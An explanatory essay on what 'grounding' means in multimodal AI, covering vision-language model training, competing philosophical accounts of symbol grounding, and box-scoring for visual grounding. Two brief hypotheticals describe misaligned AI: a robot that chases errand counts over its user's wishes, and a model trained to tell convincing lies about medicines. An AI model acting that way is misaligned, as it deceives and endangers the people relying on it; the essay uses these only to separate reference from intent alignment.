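# What "grounding" means in multimodal AI, and how it differs from alignment with a user's intent

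## One word with several meanings

In research on artificial intelligence, "grounding" means connecting language to something outside the words: a thing in the world, a part of a picture, a document, or the understanding that two speakers share. A system can have one of these connections and lack the others. The differences matter a good deal in multimodal AI, which handles more than one kind of data, such as images and text, because it involves several of these connections at once. Whether a system is trying to do what its user wants is a separate matter, usually called intent alignment. The word "alignment" also appears in papers about grounding, but there it often means something other than intent alignment.

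### How a vision-language model works

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, which sometimes includes coordinates or actions. It usually consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model (*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025).

The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors, rows of numbers that describe different patches of the image. The language model cannot use these directly because it was trained on text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words), representing each token as a vector of a fixed length. The projector, which other papers call a connector, adapter or merger, converts the image features into vectors of that same length. The image becomes N "visual tokens", the text becomes K ordinary ones, and the language model receives a single sequence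 of N + K vectors. As with text alone, it then estimates how probable each possible next token is, given everything before it, and writes its answer one token at a time.

*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups designs for the middle part into three families. Projection passes the features through a small network. Query-based connectors use learned vectors to extract and compress information from the image before it reaches the language model. Layer-wise fusion gives the language model access to the image inside several of its layers. Real models mix these designs. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token and also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language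 model.

Training usually runs in four stages, which the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists as pretraining the encoder, aligning the connector to a language model, instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning. Many developers skip the first stage by using an existing encoder. Such encoders have often learned by a contrastive method, which rewards the network for giving similar vectors to an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors to an image and another image's caption.

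The developers train the connector next. They freeze the encoder and the language model, show the system an image, and have it predict the caption token by token. Training changes only the connector's parameters, to make the correct caption more probable. *V-GIFT* (2026) calls this stage "vision-language alignment", and *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) calls it "modality alignment". The amount of data varies widely. One of the models that the latter paper examines used 558,000 image-text pairs and another, Cambrian-8B, used 2.5 million, while Qwen3-VL's developers used about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition data before they trained the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. In every case the stage matches one set of vectors to another, so a model can be well aligned in this sense before it has received any instructions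 from a user.

In the third stage, the model learns to follow instructions from examples of requests about images paired with good answers. Developers now generally update both the language model and the connector during this stage, and sometimes the encoder too. But one model built on Llama 3.1 keeps the language model's weights frozen throughout multimodal training. A newer approach, "native" multimodal pretraining, introduces images early in the language model's own pretraining.

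The last stage often includes preference training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. In the basic procedure, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict the raters' choices and score new answers in their place. A rater may prefer an answer because it fits the image, is polite or is short, and the reason cannot be determined from the choice alone. Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, so a model trained this way has not necessarily been shaped by anyone's preferences.

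### A relation with blanks to fill

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* alone uses "grounding" in several ways. "Temporal grounding" means tying events to moments in a video, "visual grounding" means locating things in a picture, and "image-grounded reasoning" means drawing conclusions from what a picture shows. "Grounded" captions are fuller descriptions of an image. The report also uses "alignment" both for the connector stage and for matching video frames to timestamps.

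In *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to the lack of a consistent definition, which leaves it unclear "how to ground, what to ground, and where to ground". A practical remedy is to specify, in each claim about grounding, what is grounded, what it is grounded in, and what would count as failure.

Four meanings of "grounding" cover most work on images and text. Symbol grounding is whatever makes a system's internal states or words be about things in the world without an outside interpreter supplying the meaning. It fails if the words mean something only to the people who read them. Visual grounding is finding the region of an image that a phrase describes, and it fails when the system picks the wrong region. Factual grounding is the support that a given source, such as a document or an image, provides for a statement,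 and it fails when the source does not support the statement. Communicative grounding is the process by which two parties establish that one has understood what the other meant, and it fails when they continue with different understandings, possibly without noticing.

The four meanings of "grounding" involve different kinds of things. In visual grounding, an annotator can draw a box around the correct region of an image and score a system's answer against it. Symbol grounding can't be scored this way because researchers disagree about what would count as a right answer. Communicative grounding is the only one of the four that needs a second party.

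### Two white mugs

Suppose a household robot runs on a vision-language model. Its camera shows two white mugs on a table, one empty and the other holding the user's unfinished tea. The user says, "Take the white mug to the sink."

Symbol grounding concerns whether anything inside the robot is about mugs at all. The robot may carry out the errand without a fault even if its internal vectors are just numbers that engineers and users interpret as standing for mugs. Adding a camera does not obviously settle this, since pixels also reach the model as numbers.

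Visual grounding means finding the part of the camera image that "the white mug" describes. A box around the kettle would be wrong, but two mugs in the image fit the words equally well. The phrase has the form of a referring expression, which a speaker uses to pick out a particular thing. A system that must return exactly one box has to choose between the mugs on some basis other than the description.

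The command cannot be factually grounded or ungrounded, because it makes no claim. But if the robot reports "The mug on the left is empty", that report is factually grounded only if the image supports it. If the camera is too low to see into the mug, the report could be true without being grounded in the image.

Communicative grounding concerns which mug the user meant, and whether the user and robot have established that between them. The user's words do not specify the mug. Most people would guess the empty one, but a user who has given up on cold tea might well mean the other. The robot could ask, or hold up one mug and wait for a nod. If it simply takes the empty mug and that is the one the user meant, the result is right, but neither party checked beforehand that they agreed.

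Intent alignment concerns whether the robot is trying to do what the user wants. A robot that is trying might still pour away the tea because it misjudged which mug the user had in mind. Another might know exactly which mug the user meant, locate it perfectly and describe it truthfully, while aiming at something else, such as finishing as many errands per hour as it can. Bajaj and colleagues close their article by naming "dynamic grounding and alignment with user intent" together as goals for future systems, where dynamic grounding is grounding that the parties build up through interaction. A good household robot should have both. But if a robot asked "Which one?" every time, it would show some skill at dynamic grounding, and we still wouldn't know why it was asking.

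### Earlier attempts to sort the meanings

In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) surveyed how researchers use the word. From a large database of research papers, they took those from 1980 to 2020 that mention grounding in the title or abstract. They recorded, among other things, what each paper grounded language in and by which technique. They conclude that researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds systems for handling human language) use the term for any linking of text to data or to a non-textual modality. This is their characterisation of the field, not a count, but it is believable given the range of material they collected, which includes images, videos, speech, knowledge bases, tables, computer programs, colours and brain signals.

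New datasets multiplied over the years, especially for images, with no similar rise for conversation or for agents that act in an environment. Most tasks assumed common ground between person and machine instead of having the two establish it, and work in more than one language was rare. One acknowledged limit of the collection is that a search for the word "grounding" misses research on the same problems under other names. This matters less for studying how people use the word than it would for surveying the problems themselves.

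Chandu and colleagues list "alignment" among the techniques for grounding. They use the word to mean matching one kind of representation to another, such as a phrase to a location in an image. Alignment in this sense is a way of doing grounding and does not involve the user's intent.

Chandu and colleagues contrast the NLP usage with a definition from cognitive science, where grounding is the process by which two speakers build the shared information they need to communicate. An example in their appendix resembles the one with the two mugs: a person asks an agent to put a dragon fruit on the rack, there are several racks, and the agent ought to ask which. They argue that the cognitive-science definition includes the NLP one, and they describe four stages in reaching common ground: locating a concept, checking it against outside knowledge, applying common sense, and reaching a consensus personal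 to the two parties. Bajaj and colleagues object that these stages are too vague to standardise anything. For a drone that has to fly safely, they ask which outside sources should come first, such as weather or airspace rules, how anyone would measure the drone's common sense, and whether it should stick to its own past experience when a human instruction contradicts it.

In *Grounding as a side-effect of grounding*, the linguist Staffan Larsson makes a simpler division between symbol grounding, which connects words to perception and the world, and communicative grounding, which adds to the common ground in dialogue. Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann adopt this division in *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, a survey that started from 448 papers. They report that NLP mostly uses "grounding" in the first sense, while cognitive science and dialogue theory use it in the second. In passing, they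 broaden the first sense by including objects, documents and images in the "world" to which symbols connect. It then counts as symbol grounding when a word is about a mug, when a phrase picks out a patch of pixels, and when a document supports a sentence, although any of these can fail while the others hold.

The finest division is philosophical. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, want to know whether the internal states of a language model can be about the world, a doubt that two well-known thought experiments press, one about learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary and one about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. They find five notions of grounding in the literature:

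- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, as the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, refers to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to representations of sensation and movement in the same system. The concept "football" would be tied to the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
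- Communicative grounding connects speakers, who calibrate what they mean until they share it.
- Epistemic grounding connects language to information in a knowledge base. Their example is MYCIN, an early expert system that searched a store of medical rules for diagnoses matching a patient's symptoms.

They then argue by elimination that only referential grounding can answer their question. Sensorimotor grounding ties one representation to another inside the same system, but it doesn't explain how the sensory representation came to be about anything. Relational grounding has a further problem, because indefinitely many networks of words could be internally coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which one fits the actual world. Communicative grounding relies on speakers whose representations already have content, and grounding in a knowledge base relies on entries that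 already have meaning.

Referential grounding corresponds closely to symbol grounding, and communicative grounding is much the same in both schemes. Sensorimotor and relational grounding are better seen as proposed explanations of symbol grounding than as separate tasks for a system. Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, offered sensorimotor grounding as the solution.

Epistemic grounding is the sense closest to factual grounding, but the two match only loosely. It concerns the link between language and stored information, and a system can retrieve the right record and still misreport it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also include under this heading the suggestion that a language model's weights may work like a knowledge base. Support from weights would not amount to factual grounding, because nobody can check a sentence against them as they can against a document or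 a photograph.

Visual grounding is not one of the five kinds. Sensorimotor grounding sounds similar, but it links two representations inside a system, whereas visual grounding picks out a region of a particular image that anyone can inspect. Visual grounding also differs from referential grounding, because the camera image of the mug is itself a representation, and a correct box around part of it doesn't explain how anything in the robot comes to be about the mug on the table.

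| Meaning | Larsson's division | Coelho Mollo and Millière's division |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Symbol grounding | Referential; sensorimotor and relational as proposed explanations |
| Visual grounding | Falls under symbol grounding | No counterpart |
| Factual grounding | Under symbol grounding only as Anikina and colleagues extend it | Epistemic, loosely |
| Communicative grounding | Communicative grounding | Communicative |

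The different lists reflect a disagreement about which kind of grounding comes first. Chandu and colleagues treat linking words to data as one part of communicative grounding, while Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that referential grounding underlies the other kinds. Larsson holds that symbol grounding can be a side effect of communicative grounding, because people adjust the meanings of their words as they sort out misunderstandings. If the user tells the robot "That's a beaker, not a mug", the robot can correct how it classifies what it sees, and it then uses the word "mug" a little more accurately. Larsson's account probably does not contradict Coelho Mollo and Millière's, because it assumes that speakers already perceive the world and explains how they fine-tune their words. The claim that one definition contains all the others is harder to defend, because a system can match a phrase to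 a region of a photograph, correctly or incorrectly, without any conversation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière keep the five-way list unchanged in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog. Cojocariu (2026), one of their critics, also accepts the list in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* and agrees that only the referential notion bears on whether language models' states are about the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the list because it challenges the border between relational and referential grounding. It argues that if a language model can refer to things at all, it does so through relations among words, because human talk about the world has left traces in those relations and training turns the traces into stable numerical structure. Such a model would then achieve referential grounding through relational grounding, and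 the two could not be assessed separately.

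## Symbol grounding: how words come to be about things

Doubts about whether relations among words can connect them to the world are older than language models. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the problem about the artificial intelligence of the time, which mostly manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. One well-known example was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. SHRDLU accepted commands such as "Pick up a big red block" and moved virtual blocks around a simulated world. It could do this because its code tied "red" and "block" to particular features of the simulation. Winograd knew what a block was, but it is much less clear that anything inside SHRDLU was about blocks, except because he had set it up that way.

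Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on an interpreter. If ants happen to trace a word in the sand, the word has only extrinsic meaning, which it gets from whoever reads it.

### A dictionary and an octopus

Suppose a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads to another string to look up. It might eventually memorize the whole dictionary and still not know which string is the word for a horse, because words are defined only by other words. Harnad called this the symbol merry-go-round. It matters that the learner has no first language, because an English speaker might work out some of the words the way people break ciphers, by using what she already knows about horses and languages.

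To avoid defining symbols only by other symbols, Harnad proposed tying some of them to representations that are not symbols. An "iconic" representation is a transformed copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A "categorical" representation keeps only the features that horses share and that distinguish them from other things. The name "horse" can then attach to the category. Once a few names are grounded this way, the system can learn others from definitions. For example, if it already has "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from a description. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic system to combine their names.

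A vision-language model is similar to this hybrid, with an encoder that extracts stable features from images and a language model that combines words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding applies to both, because the sensory side needs grounding too. If the pattern on the retina is about the horse because it resembles the horse, then the resemblance connects the system to the world, and the link between word and pattern only passes that connection along to the word.

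In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to raise a similar worry about language models. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" to anything, so it has no useful answer.

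Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between language and something outside it, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They call the observable side of language "form", which includes ink, bytes and mouth movements. They conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning", a claim that *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* quotes and disputes.

The bear story is a poor test of whether a system understands language. A language model has been trained on far more text about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever telegraph to each other, so it may well give sound advice. That would not refute Bender and Koller, because their conclusion rests on what meaning is, not on how well a system performs. But if good answers can't count against their conclusion, conversation can't settle the question, and both sides need an account of what meaning requires.

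### What makes a state about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account from the philosophy of cognitive science, where philosophers have long asked how activity in a brain can be about an edge or a city. They first require that whatever gives the most basic states their meaning be a natural relation that doesn't already involve meaning. Otherwise the explanation would be circular, as dictionary definitions are.

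One such relation is the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. Fire causes smoke, so smoke indicates that there is probably a fire. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in front of an animal activate them. But every effect carries information about its cause, and it would be absurd to say that every effect represents its cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that the system must use the signal because of the information it carries, for example to find food.

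The account so far doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke without fire is not an error, but edge neurons make an error when they fire at a Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the outline of a triangle that nobody has drawn. In this argument, biological function explains the difference. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. Evolution favoured the edge neurons because they responded to edges, so responding to edges is their function, and firing without an edge is a failure to perform it. Learning during an individual's life can also create functions. A state can have a function even if it often fails to perform it. For example, a predator detector that gives many false alarms may serve an animal better than one that misses a single predator.

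On this account, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and a history of selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that philosophers of cognitive science broadly agree on these conditions but disagree over the details. The rest of the argument depends on the claim that history can determine what a state is about, so a reader who doubts that claim has reason to stop here.

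### How a model that only reads text could qualify

A language model trained on text has had no direct contact with mugs or cities, but the people who wrote the text have, and the world has left traces in what they wrote. Some traces are in grammar and word order. People tend to tell events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things next to each other. Other traces are in which words occur together. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* gives the example of "Paris", which appears near "Louvre" and "Seine" because of how people have visited, mapped and described the city. The article concedes that Bender and Koller are right if "form" means marks cut off from any use, but ordinary text is not cut off in this way.

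Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that text gives a model an indirect version of the informational relation, and they argue that the indirectness is not an obstacle. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's meaning depends on people for its origin, as much human meaning does, but they distinguish this from meaning that exists only because someone interprets the output.

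The function requirement is harder to meet. In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model to reduce −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. A model that predicts a popular falsehood wherever the text contains one succeeds by this measure. Because predictions are judged only against the text, pretraining doesn't obviously give any internal state the function of tracking mugs.

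Coelho Mollo and Millière find an outside standard in preference training. In their simplified example, judges compare answers only for truth, preferring those with more true information and fewer falsehoods. Developers then train the model on these preferences using direct preference optimisation, which needs no second model to predict the judges' choices. This training strengthens whichever internal states help the model give truer answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the facts. The states thereby acquire the function of tracking parts of the world, and a false answer can count as a failure of that function. Symbol grounding is therefore compatible with occasional hallucinations, meaning false statements about the world.

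In practice, developers using preference training usually ask for helpful and harmless answers as well as honest ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these standards also depend on the world outside the text, since whether an answer helped depends on whether the user's task went well. But they base their argument mainly on factual accuracy, and they limit it to subjects where training emphasised accuracy.

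They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found directions in the model's internal activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the activity so that a piece changed from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the model was using this information to predict moves.

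But Othello, unlike most text, has explicit rules and a fixed stock of pieces, squares and legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pretraining probably produces such states only in limited areas. They suggest that examples in a prompt can sometimes also supply a standard set by the world. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical coordinates in a colour space, then asked for the coordinates of other colours. Whether an answer is right depends on what the colour looks like.

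Because the argument depends on a model's history, two models with identical weights can differ in whether they are grounded. If an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model exactly, the two would give the same answers to every prompt. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, only the trained model would be grounded, because nothing in the other's history makes any of its outputs correct or incorrect. Examining a model's behaviour and all its weights would therefore not be enough to establish symbol grounding. An investigator would also have to know how the model came to have those weights. In practice that means knowing what the developers rewarded, which outsiders often cannot find out.

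### Later versions of the argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière first posted the paper in April 2023, revised it in June 2025 and published it in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The published version keeps the two central conditions for grounding: an informational relation to the world, and a history of selection that gives a state the function of carrying that information. They still argue that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

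The definition of sensorimotor grounding seems to have broadened. In the 2025 text, the term covers only links between representations within a system. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the published version also applies it to direct contact between sensors and the world. This addresses the objection that a camera does more than link two representations, because light from a mug reaches it. The published paper can accept this and still deny that direct contact is necessary.

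### What images add

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, images aren't necessary for symbol grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images aren't sufficient, citing how particular systems learn.

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions through contrastive training. People took the pictures and wrote the captions, so CLIP's internal states carry information about the world, much as a language model's do. But the training rewarded CLIP only for pairing each picture with the caption that came with it. If someone had captioned a photograph of a bowl "a mug", matching the two would have counted as correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure on CLIP to track the world beyond what the matching required, and they doubt that its states are about things in the world.

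This verdict is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello-GPT. Othello-GPT was also learning a task with a standard internal to its data, and they argue that it came to track the board because doing so was an efficient way to predict moves. Tracking mugs could likewise be an efficient way to match pictures of mugs with their captions. The rules of Othello connect moves to board positions much more tightly than photographs constrain captions, which is some reason to treat the cases differently. But the difference seems to be one of degree, so the argument probably supports no verdict stronger than "doubtful".

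Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that if developers align a vision-language model's modalities by training only the connector and keeping the language model frozen, the combined system inherits whatever symbol grounding the language model already had, and the images add nothing to it. Their reasoning covers only frozen language models, however, and developers now commonly continue training the language model on images. If they also reward it for describing pictured scenes correctly, then by the same two conditions the reward could give the model new states with the function of tracking what is in those scenes.

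The same distinction applies to robots. In SayCan, a language model splits a spoken instruction into small steps that a robot can perform, but the developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot didn't make its words any more about the world. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA learned to turn images and instructions directly into robot actions, with success in physical tasks as the standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training plausibly strengthens symbol grounding, because it favours internal states that carry information about the objects the robot has to handle.

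### Preference training as a cause of reference

In this argument, reference is one effect of preference training. This does not imply that a model whose words refer must be aligned, even though preference training is also a standard technique for getting models to do what people want. When Coelho Mollo and Millière write of aligning a model "with the norm of factual accuracy", they mean training that rewards true answers. They do not offer the resulting reference as evidence about what the model is trying to do.

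The argument doesn't work in reverse either. If the researchers are right about Othello-GPT, it has states about the board without any preference training, so reference doesn't show that such training took place or what it was for. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for telling convincing lies about medicines. To avoid the truth reliably, the model would need states that carry information about what the medicines really do, and training would strengthen those states for that reason. They would meet the two conditions as well as an honest model's would. A system may well need states about mugs before it can try to do anything with a mug, but that makes reference a precondition at most.

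Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether language models understand anything, know what their words mean or have mental lives at all. They compare a model's grounded states to edge neurons, which represent edges without knowing anything about them.

### Objections

In a 2024 paper, Grindrod objected to giving preference training such an important role. Models are already impressive after pretraining, and he finds it odd that a fairly marginal adjustment afterwards should give them meaning they lacked before. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether it has meaning, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and a complicated system might have none. This answers the objection as Grindrod put it. They are still committed to saying that two models with almost the same abilities could differ in whether their words refer, but anyone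 who accepts the case of the two identical sets of weights has already accepted a stranger claim.

A more serious difficulty is that, in preference training, judges reward answers they believe to be true. States that track the facts and states that track the judges' beliefs earn the same reward when the judges are right, but the states that track their beliefs earn more when the judges are wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside philosophical worries about exactly which content a state has, considering such worries misplaced in a scientific theory of representation. That may be acceptable if the only question is whether a state is about anything outside the text, because people's beliefs are outside the text too. But a state about mugs is different from a state about what people believe about mugs, and the argument doesn't explain how preference training would produce one and not the other.

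The same part of the argument comes under pressure from Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, who propose to replace the yes-or-no question with an audit. The evaluator first fixes a context, a type of meaning, the disturbances that the system should withstand and the range of situations it will face. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", and the audit would ask five things about it:

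- Authenticity: do the mechanisms that connect words to meanings run inside the robot, and, for a stronger claim, did the robot acquire them through its own learning?
- Preservation: do single words such as "red" and "mug" keep their meanings as the robot processes them?
- Faithfulness: does the robot's interpretation of the whole command match the intended one, and did success at such tasks shape the internal states behind it?
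- Robustness: does a typing error or a change of lighting alter the interpretation only slightly?
- Compositionality: can a robot that has learned "left of" and "behind" separately cope with "the red mug behind the bowl" in a new kitchen?

In Quigley and Maynard's notation, a function Φ turns words into internal representations, Γ turns these into concepts, and A maps the concepts to meanings in the chosen context. For a word or phrase s, the evaluator measures the distance between A(Γ(Φ(s))) and the intended meaning I(s). In a vision task, the distance might depend on how much the region the system selects overlaps the correct one, with penalties for mistaken spatial relations. Quigley and Maynard call the map A "alignment", another use of the word unrelated to a user's wishes. Accuracy alone counts for little in this scheme, because a system that answers a fixed set of questions correctly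 may fail when someone rephrases them.

Quigley and Maynard conclude that language models match intended meanings fairly well and tolerate small disturbances on linguistic tasks, but that the models' internal states haven't been selected for success at tasks in the world unless the models have interacted with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that judges of truth indirectly supply a standard based on the world. Neither position is obviously right. When a mug slips from a robot's gripper, the robot gets direct feedback about the mug. A judge's feedback reflects the mug only to the extent that the judge is right about it, which is the same difficulty about facts and beliefs as before. The audit shows where the two sides disagree, but it can't yet settle the dispute by measurement, because Quigley and Maynard mostly leave open how to calculate the distances in practice.

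The computational linguist David Schlangen objects to the assumption that grounding consists of linking words to non-linguistic data such as images, because this omits the norms that govern how people use words. Someone who calls a bowl a mug has broken a public standard. Other speakers can correct her, and she can dispute the correction. The theory of function also includes a kind of norm, since a state can fail to do what it is for, but nobody can hold a neuron that detects edges to a rule when it misfires. Schlangen's point therefore challenges the idea that functions explain everything about correct and incorrect use of language. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that an internal state can be about edges or mugs.

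*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that reference can reach a model through text, but objects to picturing reference as a hook between one word and one thing. It describes the reference of a word such as "Paris" as a "profile", a pattern of use that includes telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, drawing the right inferences and accepting corrections. On this view, language models have at most a derivative form of reference, inherited from human writing. The article mainly criticizes Coelho Mollo and Millière for saying too little about how the numbers inside a model come to support reference.

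To fill this gap, the article cites experiments inside trained models. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, in Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Other researchers found neurons in an earlier model, BERT, that contributed to its expression of particular facts, and explored changing those neurons to update or erase the facts. Such interventions show that a model uses these internal states, but not what the states are about. The Golden Gate feature could be about the bridge or about a family of texts in which the bridge comes up, and amplifying it would have much the same effect either way.

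The "derivative" and "intrinsic" positions are closer than those words suggest. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's meanings come from people. They would disagree with the article only if it meant that those meanings still depend on an interpreter each time the model runs, and its emphasis on structures active inside the model suggests otherwise.

Some philosophers think reference requires even less. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text already have histories of referring to things, and Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of a name such as "Napoleon" through the chain of people who have used it. If they are right, the words in a model's outputs can refer without any preference training. The selection history would then matter only for the further claim that the model's internal states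 are about something.

Reference has some importance even without understanding, because a state can be accurate or inaccurate only if it is about something. A sceptic can still object that people who ask whether a machine means what it says want to know whether it understands, and that reference alone is a minor achievement if neurons in the visual cortex already have it. The objection is fair when applied to conversation, since nobody would accept that a listener had understood a request merely because some of her neurons represented edges.

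### What this settles about the two mugs

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the camera doesn't determine whether anything inside the household robot is about mugs. Suppose its developers took a language model that preference training had made more truthful and connected it to a camera and an arm without training it further. Its states would be as much about mugs as they were when it handled only text. If they also trained it on errands and strengthened whatever helped it bring the right objects to the sink, it could gain states whose function is to track the objects in front of it.

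That history would change what counts as a mistake by the robot. If a robot with the history carries off a beaker, a state whose function is to track mugs has misrepresented the beaker. A robot without it has no such state, and carrying off the beaker is a mistake only because people wanted a different outcome.

Neither history determines which white mug to take. States about white mugs apply equally to the one with tea in it and the empty one. The robot could even have a separate, perfectly grounded state for each mug and still have no basis for choosing between them. The audit that Quigley and Maynard propose would not help, because it compares the robot's interpretation with an intended meaning that the evaluator has to supply. An evaluator can usually work out which object "the red mug to the left of the bowl" refers to by looking at the kitchen, but would have to ask the user which one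 they meant by "the white mug".

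## Visual grounding: locating what a phrase describes

In visual grounding, a system receives an image and a referring expression, such as "the red mug to the left of the bowl", and returns the region that the expression describes. The region is usually a box with sides parallel to the edges of the image, given as the coordinates of two opposite corners (x1, y1, x2, y2). Some systems instead return a mask, which marks the individual pixels that belong to the object. Researchers can test visual grounding without settling what makes an internal state represent a mug, because anyone can inspect the region.

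This task is called referring expression comprehension. In a related task, phrase grounding, the system receives a whole sentence about the image and must find a region for each noun phrase in it. Given "A man in a hat stirs his tea", it must find the man, the hat and the tea. The survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020) reserves the term "visual grounding" for phrase grounding, while *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) uses it for both tasks.

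### Scoring a box

An evaluator compares the system's box with one that a person has drawn around the right object. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

IoU(b, b*) = area(b ∩ b*) / area(b ∪ b*)

Here b is the system's box and b* is the correct one. The result is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

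Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the system returns a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. The usual pass mark is 0.5, so this box passes. Accuracy at that mark, often written Acc@0.5, is the percentage of expressions for which the system's box passes.

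A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. The same box could be 33 pixels off and still pass, compared with 14 pixels at 0.75 and only 5 at 0.9. Many papers therefore also report results at the stricter thresholds.

If a second, identical mug stands elsewhere on the table, a perfect box around that mug scores 0 because it doesn't overlap the correct box. A box around the kettle also scores 0, so IoU doesn't distinguish a reasonable guess about an unclear phrase from an obvious mistake.

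It can also give credit to a model that doesn't choose between two objects. If the two mugs touch and each fills its own 100 by 100 box, a single box around both covers 20,000 pixels and has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with either mug. *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026) accepts a score of exactly 0.5, so this box would pass. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a score above 0.5, so it would fail. If there were a gap between the mugs, the box around both would fail under either rule.

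### From matching regions to writing coordinates

Early systems often worked in two stages. A detector proposed regions that might contain objects, and a second component scored each region against the expression. If the detector missed the mug, the second component could not recover it. One-stage systems instead use the expression as they predict boxes, and developers train the whole system together.

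MDETR (2021), GLIP (2022) and Grounding DINO (2024) brought this approach to detectors that search for whatever a text describes. An ordinary detector has a fixed list of categories and scores each candidate box for each category. These models replace the list with the words of the text. They compute vectors for the candidate boxes and for the words, update each set using the other, and learn which boxes go with which words. In GLIP, the score of a box for a word is the dot product of their vectors, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. For "the red mug to the left of the bowl", the box around the red mug should score highly for "red" and "mug", and the box around the bowl for "bowl". If there are two red mugs, the model must also use "to the left of" to choose between them.

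Current vision-language models usually write the box as text. To test Qwen3-VL, its developers gave it an image and the instruction "Locate every object that matches the description", followed by the expression and a request for coordinates in JSON, a text format for structured data (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The language model generates the coordinates as it would any other answer, and ordinary software then converts them to pixels.

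Qwen3-VL writes coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. *GenSeg-R1* (2026), which adapts Qwen3-VL to produce masks, gives the example of an 840-by-840-pixel image, where a point 420 pixels from the left edge has a horizontal coordinate of 500. Other models add special position tokens to their vocabulary. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name with 4 billion parameters and 1,000 of these tokens.

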